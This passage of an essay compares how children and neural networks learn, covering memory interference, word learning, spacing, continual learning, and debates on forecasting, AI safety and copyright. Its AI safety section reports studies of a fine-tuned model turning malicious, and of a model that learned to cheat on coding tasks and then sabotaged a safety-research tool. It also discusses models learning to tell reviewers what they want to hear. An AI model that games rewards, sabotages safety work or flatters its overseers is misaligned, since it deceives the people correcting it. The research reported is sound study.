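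McCloskey and Cohen's network started without any knowledge, which made its forgetting worse. Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington later found that interference disappeared in highly structured subjects if a network had first trained on a random sample of examples, because new examples then resembled familiar ones. A ten-year-old or a pretrained language model similarly has prior knowledge to build on. A network that seems to have forgotten everything can also often, but not always, relearn it quickly, which means that some trace was left.

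Animals can also forget catastrophically. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again. They learned the second change no faster than the first, as if the original training had left no trace. Rats that had learned both delays during the same period could later switch between them quickly. An ordinary backpropagation network would behave in almost the same way.

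*Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* (1995) found that people learning movements sometimes showed catastrophic interference and sometimes seemed immune to it. A year later, Thomas Brashers-Krug, Reza Shadmehr and Emilio Bizzi reported that the outcome depended on timing. People practised moving a robotic handle that pushed their hand off course, then learned to cope with a different push. If they learned the second push immediately, they lost the benefit of the first practice, but a four-hour gap protected it. But in 2004, Graham Caithness and colleagues did several similar experiments and found no such protection.

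### Complementary learning systems

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that mammals avoid catastrophic interference by having two *complementary learning systems*. The hippocampus, a structure deep inside the brain, records an event immediately, using patterns of activity that overlap little with those for other events. The cortex learns slowly and uses overlapping patterns, which capture what many events have in common. The hippocampus later *replays* recent events to the cortex, so the cortex learns about them gradually, in between other experiences, much as the small network did when robins and penguins alternated.

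They also used a penguin in their demonstration. A network already trained on several plants and animals learned about penguins quickly when it trained only on them, but it lost some of what it had learned about other animals. When the penguin examples were mixed with the others, it learned more slowly and forgot very little.

Evidence for a separate fast store comes from Henry Molaison, whose surgeons removed much of his hippocampus on both sides in 1953 to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could form almost no lasting memories of new facts or events, though he still remembered much of his childhood. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and McNaughton found signs of replay in rats. Hippocampal cells that had fired together while the rats explored tended to fire together again during sleep. In 2009 Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues trained rats on a maze and, while the rats slept afterwards, interrupted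 the bursts of activity in which replay occurs. These rats learned the maze more slowly.

The theory predicts that sleep soon after learning helps, especially when a memory is still weak. In 2018 Emma Axelsson, Jessica Horst and colleagues reported that two-and-a-half-year-olds who napped after working out the meanings of new words kept what they had learned, while children who stayed awake forgot some of it. In a later experiment, children got extra help remembering the words, and napping made no difference. This fits the prediction, but sleep could also help because sleeping children don't learn anything else that interferes.

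New information that fits existing knowledge should also need less replay, because it doesn't require large changes to the cortex's connections. In 2007 Dorothy Tse, Richard Morris and colleagues taught rats where to find several flavours of food in an arena. The rats could then learn the location of a new flavour in a single trial, and they still remembered it if the researchers damaged the hippocampus two days after that trial. McRae and Hetherington's pretrained networks had shown a similar benefit from earlier learning.

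Engineers avoid most interference during pretraining by shuffling the data, so that each batch mixes many subjects. Some also use explicit replay. DeepMind's 2015 program for playing Atari games stored its recent experience and trained on random samples from it, and its designers compared this to the hippocampus. The model in the First 1,000 Days study learned hardly any words without replay. Brains seem to have found a similar solution to the same problem, but they carry it out quite differently. A computer can store exact copies of its data and go over them in any order, while a brain keeps only partial records. Replay in rats is also much faster than the original events, can run backwards, and favours some experiences over others.

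### Words learned from one mention

In 1978 Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett introduced three-year-olds to an invented colour word by asking for "the chromium one, not the red one". Seven to ten days later, 8 of 19 children could pick out the right colour from nine objects, according to *Remembering New Words* (Wojcik, 2013). Random guessing would give about 2 of 19. Psychologists call this quick first guess at a word's meaning *fast mapping*, and people often contrast it with learning in neural networks, which need thousands of examples.

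However, many later studies tested children straight away, or made the words unusually easy to remember. In *Fast mapping across time*, Vlach and Sandhofer (2012) had three-year-olds measure six unfamiliar objects as a game. The experimenter named only one, once and in passing: "Let's measure the koba." A different experimenter later put all six objects on a table with four familiar ones and asked for the koba. Separate groups of 18 children took this test after different delays.

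About 70% of the children chose correctly straight after the game, just over 30% a week later and just over 10% after a month. A child guessing among the ten objects would be right 10% of the time, or 17% after ruling out the familiar ones, so the result after a month is no evidence that the children remembered the word. Adults also forgot it. But when the experimenter shook the object, repeated its name several times and had the children say it, just over 60% of the children still knew the word a month later.

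Two-year-olds can forget even faster. In Horst and Samuelson's *Fast mapping but poor retention by 24-month-old infants* (2008), children were excellent at working out which object a new name referred to, but very poor at remembering the name five minutes later. They remembered better when the experimenter named the object directly. In *Where's the Advantage?*, children who worked out a word's meaning by elimination were no better at remembering it after five minutes than children who arrived at the meaning in other ways.

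Memory lasts longer as infants grow. Researchers tied a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile so that kicking moved it. Two-month-olds remembered this link for a day, and six-month-olds for two weeks. In a similar task with a toy train, 18-month-olds remembered for 13 weeks, as Wojcik reports. These babies had practised, though, so the figures don't show what they would remember after one experience.

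A toddler's vocabulary also grows more slowly than fast mapping might suggest. *Prior Exposure and Toddlers' Sleep-Related Memory for Novel Words* reports that children hear about 17,000 words a day and learn about 10 new ones every two weeks in their first two years. That is roughly 24,000 words heard for each new word learned. Most of those are other words, so the ratio doesn't show how many times a child must hear a particular word to learn it, but one mention is rarely enough for lasting knowledge.

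### Three Dalmatians

How can one or two examples reveal a meaning at all? If someone points at a Dalmatian and says "fep", the word could mean Dalmatians, dogs or animals. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, argue that people use a statistical clue, the *size principle*. If a speaker picks examples at random from everything a word covers, the probability of a particular set of n examples is

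P(examples | meaning) = (1/size)ⁿ

Here, size is the number of things the word covers. The formula applies only if the meaning includes all the examples; otherwise, the probability is zero.

Suppose a word could mean either "Dalmatians", which covers 10 objects, or "dogs", which covers 100. A given Dalmatian has a 1 in 10 chance of being the example under the narrow meaning and 1 in 100 under the broad one, so one labelled Dalmatian favours the narrow meaning by 10 to 1. Three favour it by 10³, or 1,000 to 1, because three examples drawn from all dogs would be very unlikely to all be Dalmatians.

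The learner also has expectations about what words usually mean. If a child starts out thinking that "dogs" is 20 times as likely a meaning as "Dalmatians", one example leaves "dogs" ahead by 2 to 1, but three put "Dalmatians" ahead by 50 to 1. Xu and Tenenbaum found this pattern in adults and four-year-olds, who tended to extend a word to other kinds of dog after one example but restricted it to that kind after three similar ones.

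Simple association doesn't predict this change. Suppose a delta-rule network has one input for "dog" and another for "Dalmatian". Both are on in every example, so both weights rise to 0.5, and the network gives a poodle a score of 0.5 however many Dalmatians it has seen. The size principle can still emerge from gradient descent if the network is trained to predict the examples from the word. When all the examples are Dalmatians, training then shifts probability from poodles to Dalmatians.

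The calculation depends on the assumption that the speaker draws examples from all the things the word refers to. If the speaker is naming animals at a Dalmatian breeder's kennels, every example will be a Dalmatian whatever "fep" means, and three examples are no more informative than one. In another 2007 study, Xu and Tenenbaum had some learners choose two of the examples themselves. Those learners narrowed the meaning less than learners whose teacher chose them, though both groups saw the same kinds of object.

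In 2011 John Spencer and colleagues found that the effect reversed in adults who saw the examples one at a time instead of together. Molly Lewis and Michael Frank then ran 12 experiments with 600 adults and reported in 2018 that the effect depended on whether participants first answered questions about one example or about three, not on the timing. People seem to notice such coincidences, but how they interpret them also depends on what they think the experimenter is trying to tell them.

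### In-context learning as the fast system

If training is compared to the brain's slow learning system, in-context learning is the natural but imperfect counterpart to the fast one, the hippocampus. The hippocampus stores memories for days or longer by changing synapses, whereas in-context learning leaves the model's weights unchanged. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) instead compares in-context learning to working memory, which holds a phone number while someone dials it. The paper calls ordinary learning by gradient descent *in-weight learning*.

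The two kinds of learning might explain why people sometimes do better when they practise one category at a time (blocked practice) and sometimes when the categories are mixed. In an earlier experiment, people sorted lines that differed in length and slope into two categories. Blocked practice was better by 0.47 standard deviations when a simple rule about one feature worked, and mixed practice was better by 0.33 when people had to combine both features.

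A network that could learn only by changing its weights did better with mixed practice in both tasks, because in blocked practice learning the second category overwrote what it had learned about the first. Russin and colleagues then trained a network on many simple sorting tasks until it could solve new ones with its weights frozen, using examples in its input. This network was good at learning simple rules, especially when the examples came in blocks, but poor at combining features.

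This one network could learn in both ways, and it reproduced both human effects. When it inferred the rule in context, it made few errors, so its weights hardly changed and blocked practice worked better. When in-context learning failed, the errors changed the weights, and mixed practice worked better because it prevented overwriting.

The researchers had built in part of this result by having the network practise simple rules presented in blocks, which produced the blocked advantage. The results for two language models, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, are more interesting because nobody had trained those models for the purpose. The models had to place coloured animals on a grid where the colour determined one coordinate and the animal the other. After seeing 9 of the 25 combinations in their input, both did well on the rest, and better when the examples came in blocks. In an earlier study of people,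 47 of 58 passed this test after blocked practice and 36 of 60 after mixed practice.

The same idea explains why easy learning may not last. When Russin and colleagues made it harder for their network to use earlier examples, the network made more errors and learned more slowly, but it later remembered more when its input contained no examples. People likewise remember answers better if they learned them while their working memory was overloaded.

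The training data also affect which kind of learning develops. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025) gave 530 people and many small networks a picture surrounded by a ring of other pictures and numbers. The right number was always three steps clockwise from the matching picture in the ring. Learners could discover this rule or memorise the number that went with each picture. The table compares two types of training from the study.

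| Training pictures | Test | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally common | New pictures, using the rule | 86% | 100% |
| All equally common | Familiar pictures, from memory | 7% | About 10% |
| A few very common | New pictures, using the rule | 17% | About 10% |
| A few very common | Familiar pictures, from memory | 97% | Nearly 100% |

Guessing would give 10%. Varied examples therefore helped both people and networks learn the rule, repeated examples helped them memorise, and a suitable mixture let them do both. But only people learned better when the varied examples came first.

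### When new learning helps and when it harms

Knowing one subject speeds up learning a similar one, but the new learning is also more likely to overwrite the old. Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, tested this in about 300 people, each paired with a network that received the same trials in the same order. The people and networks learned where six plants grew on a circular map in summer and in winter. A rule connected the two seasons, for example that each plant's winter location was 120 degrees clockwise from its summer one.

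Participants then learned about six new plants whose rule was the same as before or differed by 30 or 180 degrees. Finally, the researchers tested them on the original plants. With the 30-degree change, networks learned the new rule quickly and then wrongly applied it to the old plants. With the 180-degree change, they learned more slowly but returned to the old rule without trouble, because they had stored the second rule in a separate part of their internal activity.

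People showed the same pattern less consistently. In the 30-degree group, 47.5% mostly used the new rule on the old plants. Holton and colleagues call these participants "lumpers" and the others "splitters".

| Average result | Lumpers | Splitters |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in accuracy when the new plants appeared | 6 points | 21 points |
| Accuracy on a plant whose winter location they had to infer | 81% | 69% |
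| Accuracy on memorised summer locations | 60% | 67% |
| Remembering in which half they first saw a plant | 76% | 90% |

Networks with small starting weights behaved like lumpers, and those with large starting weights behaved like splitters. People can evidently suffer from much the same interference as networks, although researchers often describe people as immune to it. But participants learned the two rules in quick succession, without a night's sleep in between, so the experiment couldn't show how much consolidation would have helped.

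Interference is easier to avoid if old situations keep coming back. Peck, Lu and Rissman (2026), in *Spontaneous emergence of context-dependent statistical learning in humans and neural networks*, showed people 1,600 pictures in which the same object predicted one thing in one context and something else in another. The context changed every 50 pairs without warning. People learned both sets of associations, mostly without realizing it. Recurrent networks trained on the same number of pictures also learned both sets, if their starting weights were of moderate size.

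### Spacing

People remember something longer if they study it at intervals than if they repeat it all at once. In 2008 Nicholas Cepeda and colleagues taught more than 1,300 people obscure facts in two sessions and tested them up to a year later. The best gap between sessions grew with the time until the test, from about a day or two for a test a week later to about three weeks for a test a year later. Three-year-olds also show a spacing effect.

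In ordinary network training, the weights don't change between updates, so a network switched off for a month forgets nothing. Forgetting depends only on what the network trains on afterward, not on how much time passes. Engineers usually shuffle training examples without regard to when each was last used.

*Human-like Learning in Temporally Structured Environments* (Jones, Scott and Mozer, 2024) presents a gradient-based method that produces spacing effects. The method treats each weight as the sum of several parts that learn and decay at different speeds. A simplified version with two parts shows why this works. Suppose the correct total is 1, the fast part corrects half of any error but fades to nothing within a day, and the slow part corrects a tenth of any error and never fades.

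| | Second session at once | Second session a day later |
|---|---|---|
| Total after the first session | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Error at the start of the second session | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Total just after the second session | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Total a week later | 0.14 | 0.19 |

Cramming gives better results than spacing on an immediate test, but worse results a week later. With cramming, the fast part removes most of the error, so the slow part has less to learn from. Russin and colleagues give much the same explanation for why easily learned answers are poorly retained. The full method closely fitted human data on learning, forgetting and spacing. So ordinary training lacks a spacing effect because its weights have no timescales of their own, not because it uses gradients.

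### Storing what a model learns in use

Defenders of language models sometimes cite in-context learning, in which a model learns from examples in its input, in response to the complaint that models need too much data. In-context learning is quick, but it develops only after billions of tokens of pretraining, and the length of a model's input is limited. A million tokens is about 750,000 English words, or about 44 days of speech for a child who hears 17,000 words a day.

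In 2025 Patel described another limit. A model helping him with an essay began to make good suggestions after four paragraphs of corrections, but by the next session it had lost its understanding of his style. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and leaving written notes for the next. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that one could put examples of Patel's style in the input each time, keep notes for the model to look up, or fine-tune the model periodically. Notes work well for facts and preferences that someone can write down, but less well for a skill that takes practice.

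*Continual learning* means adding new knowledge or skills over time without losing old ones. The simplest method is to keep old training data and mix it with the new, which is a form of replay. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind instead added a penalty for changing weights that earlier tasks depended on:

new loss + (λ/2)·Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is a weight's value after the earlier tasks, Fᵢ estimates how much those tasks depended on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps important weights close to their old values and lets the others change more freely. If nearly every weight matters to an earlier task, the network has little capacity left to learn new ones.

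More recent methods try to make large language models learn continually from experience. Titans, a design from Google researchers, includes a small memory network that updates its weights by gradient descent as the model reads, with larger changes for more surprising text. This lets the model use very long inputs, but the memory normally resets for each new input. *Self-Adapting Language Models* has a model write its own training examples to store new passages permanently, but the model gradually forgot earlier ones as it learned more.

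How a model learns something also affects how much it forgets. In 2025 Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal compared models that had learned a new task equally well. Those trained by reinforcement learning had lost less of their earlier ability than those fine-tuned on supplied answers. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, which seems to lead it to solutions closer to what it already does.

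In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta gave a language model a large set of memory slots and, for each new batch of facts, changed only the slots that the model used much more for those facts than for ordinary text. Learning the facts this way lowered the model's score on an older set of questions by 11%, compared with 89% when all the weights were fine-tuned. Like the hippocampus in McClelland's theory, the method protects old memories by keeping new ones from overlapping with them, but it still stores each fact through repeated gradient steps.

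## Why the comparison is made and what is argued from it

People compared learning machines to children before there was any network that could be said to learn like a child. They use the comparison to study the mind, and now also to forecast AI progress, argue about AI safety and decide copyright cases. These arguments depend on different parts of the comparison, so evidence that supports one may be irrelevant to another.

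### From Turing's child machine to "raising" a model

In 1950, in the paper that introduced the Turing test, Alan Turing proposed educating a machine like a child. He guessed that a machine able to pass for a person in conversation would need about a billion binary digits of storage. At his own rate of a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people would need fifty years to write that much. He suggested instead writing a much simpler program that simulated a child's mind, and then teaching it. He hoped a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

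Turing also compared the search for a good child machine to evolution. The machine's design corresponded to inherited material, changes in the design to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected this search to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who found a weakness could think of a way to fix it. He saw that rewards and punishments alone would teach slowly, since each one conveys very little information. He also thought the machine could do without eyes and legs, and cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as an example of what education can achieve when teacher and pupil can communicate.

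Journalists soon took up the idea. In 1958, when Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron, an early neural network, *The New York Times* called it the "embryo" of a computer that would "grow wiser".

In the 1980s the connectionists, who modelled thought with neural networks, began to offer networks as theories of how children develop. In 1986 McClelland, Rumelhart and Geoffrey Hinton wrote that networks might provide "psychologically accurate" accounts of human thinking. Besides the past-tense network, an influential example was McClelland's 1989 model of the balance-scale task, in which children see weights on a beam and say which side will go down. Young children compare only the weights, and older ones also consider the distance from the centre. McClelland's network went through similar stages even though its connection strengths changed gradually, but he had given it extra practice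 on problems where the distances were equal. In 1996 Elman and five colleagues extended this approach into a general account of development in *Rethinking Innateness*.

Engineers now borrow many words from education. Networks "learn" from "training", sometimes with a "curriculum", and a small "student" model may copy a large "teacher". Some also compare the work to raising a child. In January 2026 Amanda Askell, a philosopher who works on the character of Anthropic's Claude models, compared her position to discovering that your six-year-old is a genius and having to be honest because the child would see through anything else.

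### Why people keep making it

Some of the shared vocabulary comes from a shared history. The Rescorla–Wagner rule and the delta rule are formally equivalent, and the formula in the prediction-error account of dopamine came from machine learning. But a word can also suggest a similarity that nobody has shown. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that researchers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and then took the names as evidence of what the programs did. He suggested calling such a part "G0034" and seeing whether it still impressed anyone. "Learning" has a similar problem, since it can mean anything from adjusting one weight to understanding a lesson.

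Children also used to be the only example of something that starts out unable to talk or reason and ends up able to do both, so anyone who wanted to build such a system had nothing else to copy. In 2018 the US military's research agency, DARPA, started a programme to give machines the common sense of an 18-month-old.

Fluent language makes the comparison feel natural even to people who know how a system works. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a simple program that mostly turned users' statements into questions. His secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Current models are far more capable and have trained on many descriptions of childhood and school, so they can also describe themselves in those terms.

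Both enthusiasts and critics of AI use the comparison. Asked about AI's energy use in February 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that training a human also takes a lot of energy, about 20 years of life and food. At 2,000 kilocalories a day, that food contains about 17,000 kilowatt-hours. Researchers have estimated that training GPT-3 took about 1.3 million kilowatt-hours, as much energy as some 75 people get from food by the age of 20. Altman also counted the evolution of everyone who had ever lived, which makes the human total much larger. Critics use the comparison to point out that models need much more text than people do. Someone who sees the numbers before choosing whether to count one lifetime or all of evolution can reach almost any conclusion.

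### What networks show about learnability

Chomsky and other linguists have argued that the speech children hear is too limited to determine the grammar they end up with, so part of the grammar must be inborn. For example, English speakers turn "the man who is tall is happy" into "is the man who is tall happy?" and never into "is the man who tall is happy?", although children rarely hear the sentences that would rule out the wrong version. Researchers can use a network to test whether such patterns can be learned from that speech alone. If a network with no built-in grammar learns the pattern from what a child hears, that speech is enough for at least one kind of learner.

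This argument can hold even if children don't use gradient descent, because it only requires the network and the child to face the same problem, which is the top level of comparison. In 2022 Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman explained that a success is informative only if the network has no advantage over the child. A failure is less informative, because the network may lack something unrelated to inborn grammar, such as someone to talk to.

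The BabyLM and Princeton networks learned a good deal from about as many words as a child hears, but they only partly meet this standard because they had advantages such as repeated text or clean synthetic speech. In 2024, Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir found that several models, including some trained on far more text than a child hears, failed to assign a higher probability to the grammatical version of certain rare and complicated sentences.

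Chomsky also objected that a model able to learn any language cannot explain why human languages have the structure they do. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues tested whether small GPT-2 models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones by training them on ordinary and altered English. In one altered version, a marker for the verb's form always came exactly four words after the verb, a counting rule found in no known language. The models learned ordinary English more easily than the altered versions. In 2025 Imry Ziv, Lan, Chemla and Katzir tested more languages and alterations and found that GPT-2 often learned the impossible versions just as easily. Networks can therefore provide evidence against the claim that a pattern is unlearnable, but still not explain why people learn the languages they do.

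A more ambitious use of networks is to learn about the mechanism of human learning. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, says that for this to work, AI and human learning would have to share a general form, at Marr's computational level, but not any particular circuit. In this form of learning, the learner produces an answer, compares it with a target and makes a small correction, using the same basic rule for every subject. Rothschild leaves open whether AI and human learning do share this form.

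AI developers made this work by finding targets for very different problems. In language modelling, the target is the next token. To train an image generator, developers add a known amount of random noise to a picture, and the network has to predict the noise. Chess is harder, because a win or loss at the end doesn't show which moves were good. Developers therefore train the network to predict how promising a position is, using its own later estimates or the final result as the target.

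Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said in 2025 that this kind of *supervised learning*, in which every example comes with a right answer, doesn't happen in nature, because squirrels don't go to school. Rothschild agrees that animals don't receive labelled examples, but thinks that brains may construct their own targets. If the brain predicts what it will see next, what it then sees is the right answer, and dopamine neurons may do something similar for rewards. The evidence for this is good in conditioning and much weaker for most of what children learn. Nobody has shown that a child learns grammar, number and how to play a board game through a single error-correcting rule.

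Rothschild draws only limited conclusions from the analogy, even if it holds. In 2002 the philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote that there were "principled reasons" why such networks could not explain structured thinking or learning from one example. The success of deep learning has largely refuted that argument. It also weakens an older one, which Rothschild traces back to Plato, that knowledge must be inborn because no one can explain how it could be learned. But humans could share a learning rule with networks and still be born with expectations about objects or number. Networks also owe much of their success to their design, and what a trained model does when it reasons through a problem no longer looks like conditioning. Trained networks therefore reduce the need to assume inborn knowledge, but the experiments on newborn animals are still better evidence about whether it exists.

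### Forecasts based on data efficiency

Many people infer from the data gap that AI is far from human-level. This assumes that human-level ability requires learning from little data, as humans do. In June 2026 Patel gave a careful version of the argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He accepted that developers could automate common tasks despite wasteful training, because they train a model once and then use it in billions of sessions. He expected more difficulty with jobs that regularly involve unfamiliar problems, and was willing to bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028 than in 2026. He left open whether AI systems that learn inefficiently could still do the research needed to make learning more efficient.

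Mathematics soon provided a test, since proving an important new theorem is about as unfamiliar a problem as there is. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By autumn 2026, OpenAI's AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Patel (2026) recounts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that it solved the problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. No mathematician has read more than a tiny fraction of what the model trained on, so the result shows that, at least in this field, a system can surpass people without learning as efficiently as they do.

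Patel changed his forecast that November. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. One reason was that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI does well, since a researcher can try many ideas and measure whether each one improves a model. He also cited Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

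The philosopher Toby Ord points out that there is little evidence that AI can ask "powerful questions" or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI companies care more about methods that work than about new theories. The reply is reasonable for AI research, but it doesn't cover work where success is hard to measure.

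Patel still thinks the gap is real and has not withdrawn his claims about data. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), published eleven days later, he said that AI was still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". He also described a study he funded, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better network designs did. But most of the improvement in data came from filtering it and generating more, which AI researchers can do without being experts in other fields. He therefore now expects automated researchers to close the gap.

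Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) sets out how that might happen. The same learning algorithm can master both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess is no good at Go. If AI researchers inside a data centre invented an algorithm that learned as efficiently as a person, it could learn most jobs from a few months of ordinary data. Critics cite how few words children need to learn language as a failing of networks, but in this argument it also proves that a much more efficient way of learning is possible.

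Poor data efficiency would still slow the process. AI understands current methods partly because people have written millions of posts and programs about them, and a method that AI had just invented would have no such literature. Collecting good examples from human experts is also easier than producing examples better than any expert's. Forethought argues that these difficulties would affect every stage about equally. Suppose three successive advances would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months. If each took 50% longer, they would take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. The total would rise from 21 to 31.5 months, but each advance would still take half as long as the one before.

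This conclusion assumes that the stages would have got shorter in the first place. Forethought concedes that a shortage of computing power could prevent that, because some improvements only work in larger training runs. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, also expects AI to become a superhuman engineer within a few years. But his *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026) argues that easier experiments won't make models "dramatically different in nature". Attempts to make training more data-efficient have also brought only modest savings so far.

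Forecasters still disagree widely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. The data gap is a good reason to expect AI to do worse where examples are scarce and results are hard to check, but it is a poor measure of how far AI is from human ability in general, because the proofs show that a system can be highly capable without learning efficiently.

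### Upbringing, evolution and values

In debates about AI safety, comparing gradient descent to learning within a human lifetime tends to support optimism. Most children who grow up with decent people become decent themselves, so perhaps developers can train good values into a model. Comparing it to evolution tends to support pessimism. Evolution selected people's ancestors for passing on their genes, yet people use contraception, so a model might also end up with goals that differ from what it was trained to do.

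Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the second argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers grow an AI rather than design it, they write, so they understand the training process but not the weights it produces. Training selects for behaviour, and many different motives can produce the same behaviour during training. They compare this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food but gave people a taste for sweetness rather than a desire for calories. People now buy sucralose, which is sweet but has almost no calories, and this would have been hard to predict from the fact that evolution rewarded finding energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's motives to be just as loosely connected to its training, with far worse results if it is much more capable than people.

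The argument's central step doesn't require training to resemble evolution closely. Suppose that in every training example, the honest answer is also the one the reviewer wants to hear. An honest model and a model that tells reviewers what they want to hear would then have the same training loss, and would differ only when the truth is unwelcome. Whether training produces the first or the second depends on the network's inductive bias, and nobody can yet predict the outcome reliably. Evolution is an example of this problem, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how often the problem will occur.

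Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that evolution is the wrong comparison for gradient descent. Evolution shaped people's values only indirectly, by adjusting the genome, which specifies how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding. Each person's values then formed during life. Gradient descent, by contrast, acts directly on the weights that produce a model's behaviour. Pope applies this to ice cream, which did not exist when people's tastes evolved. A modern child who eats it gets an immediate reward and learns to like it, as one would expect from training. The lesson for developers would be to avoid rewarding behaviour they don't want.

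The small size of the genome supports Pope's argument, because the genome is too small to encode a person's learned values. But rejecting the comparison between evolution and training only removes an argument for pessimism. It doesn't prove that training is safe. A child who gets a treat whenever the bedroom floor is clear may learn to push everything under the bed, and a model can similarly learn to satisfy a reviewer without doing what the reviewer intended.

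Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies the brain, had already rejected evolution as a model of AI training in 2021, but he is much less optimistic than Pope. He thinks upbringing works because children have inborn social drives, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, that generally make them want approval and feel bad when others suffer. A reinforcement learner without these drives could grow up in the same loving family and learn to predict people extremely well without caring about them. Nobody knows how to write these drives as a reward function.

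Byrnes sees current language models as a special case. In pretraining, a model that learns to predict what a kind person would write also becomes able to write it. A child, by contrast, can learn exactly what a teacher will say without starting to talk like one. Models can therefore pick up human manners without human drives. Byrnes is more worried about future systems that learn mostly from reward, which would no longer pick up human manners through imitation.

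Experiments on language models give some support to each side. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious or disturbing answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Training on the same code had no such effect when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code for a security class.

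Later that year, Monte MacDiarmid, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat. Once it had learned to cheat, it also tried to sabotage a tool for safety research in 12% of tests. When the training instructions said cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated but did much less harm elsewhere.

These results resemble upbringing: a narrow lesson affected the models' general conduct, and the apparent reason for an action mattered as well as the action itself. They also support Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because nobody had trained the models to be malicious or to sabotage anything. The resemblance may come from pretraining, because the training text describes many people whose small dishonesties went with larger ones.

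Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how reassuring it is that current AI systems mostly seem nice. This apparent niceness is direct evidence about these systems, which neither children nor evolution can provide. But people can still correct current systems, so it is weaker evidence of how a far more capable AI would behave. The upbringing argument works only if models have something that functions like a child's social drives, which imitating human writing only partly provides. The evolution argument wrongly assumes that training is as indirect as natural selection.

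### Copyright and the pupil who reads

AI companies train models on books, news and music that other people own, and the owners have filed dozens of lawsuits. In the United States, the main defence is *fair use*, which allows some copying without permission. Courts consider four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much was copied, and the effect on the work's market. A use is more likely to be fair if it is *transformative*, meaning it has a new purpose or character.

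In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within two days of each other on lawsuits that writers had brought over the training of language models. Judge William Alsup, in a case against Anthropic, compared the plaintiffs' complaint to objecting that "training schoolchildren to write well" would produce an explosion of competing works. He found that training was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. Judge Vince Chhabria, in a case against Meta, replied that teaching children to write was "not remotely like" making a product that lets one person generate countless competing works. He thought training without permission would often be unlawful, but he ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had not produced the evidence of market harm that he considered decisive.

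The judges disagreed on two issues, neither of which depends on how a network learns. One was whether a flood of new, non-infringing books counts as harm to the market for the old ones. The other, according to the law firm Fenwick, was whether getting the books from pirate sources defeats a claim of fair use.

One of the claims in the pupil comparison is that a model, like a reader, takes away general knowledge of language and ideas instead of the text itself. This is often true, but not always. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, had memorised much of the first *Harry Potter* book. For 42% of the book, the model had at least a 50% chance of continuing a passage word for word for 50 tokens. In 2026 some of the same researchers got a version of Claude to produce nearly the whole book. People memorise poems and scripture, but very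 few could recite a novel they hadn't tried to learn.

Some also argue that because the law lets people learn from books, it should let machines do the same. The US Copyright Office rejected this argument in a May 2025 report because fair use doesn't excuse everything a person does to learn. A student who photocopies an entire textbook may infringe copyright, even though reading a borrowed one is legal. Training also involves making copies, which reading does not, and that would be true even if children learned by gradient descent.

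The first US appeals court to rule on AI training paid little attention to the learning process. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit upheld a ruling against Ross Intelligence, which had used material from Thomson Reuters' legal database Westlaw to train a rival search engine. The court called it an ordinary copyright case, although Ross's lawyer had warned at the June hearing that the ruling under appeal threatened "the core technology of the AI revolution" (Third Circuit transcript, 2026).

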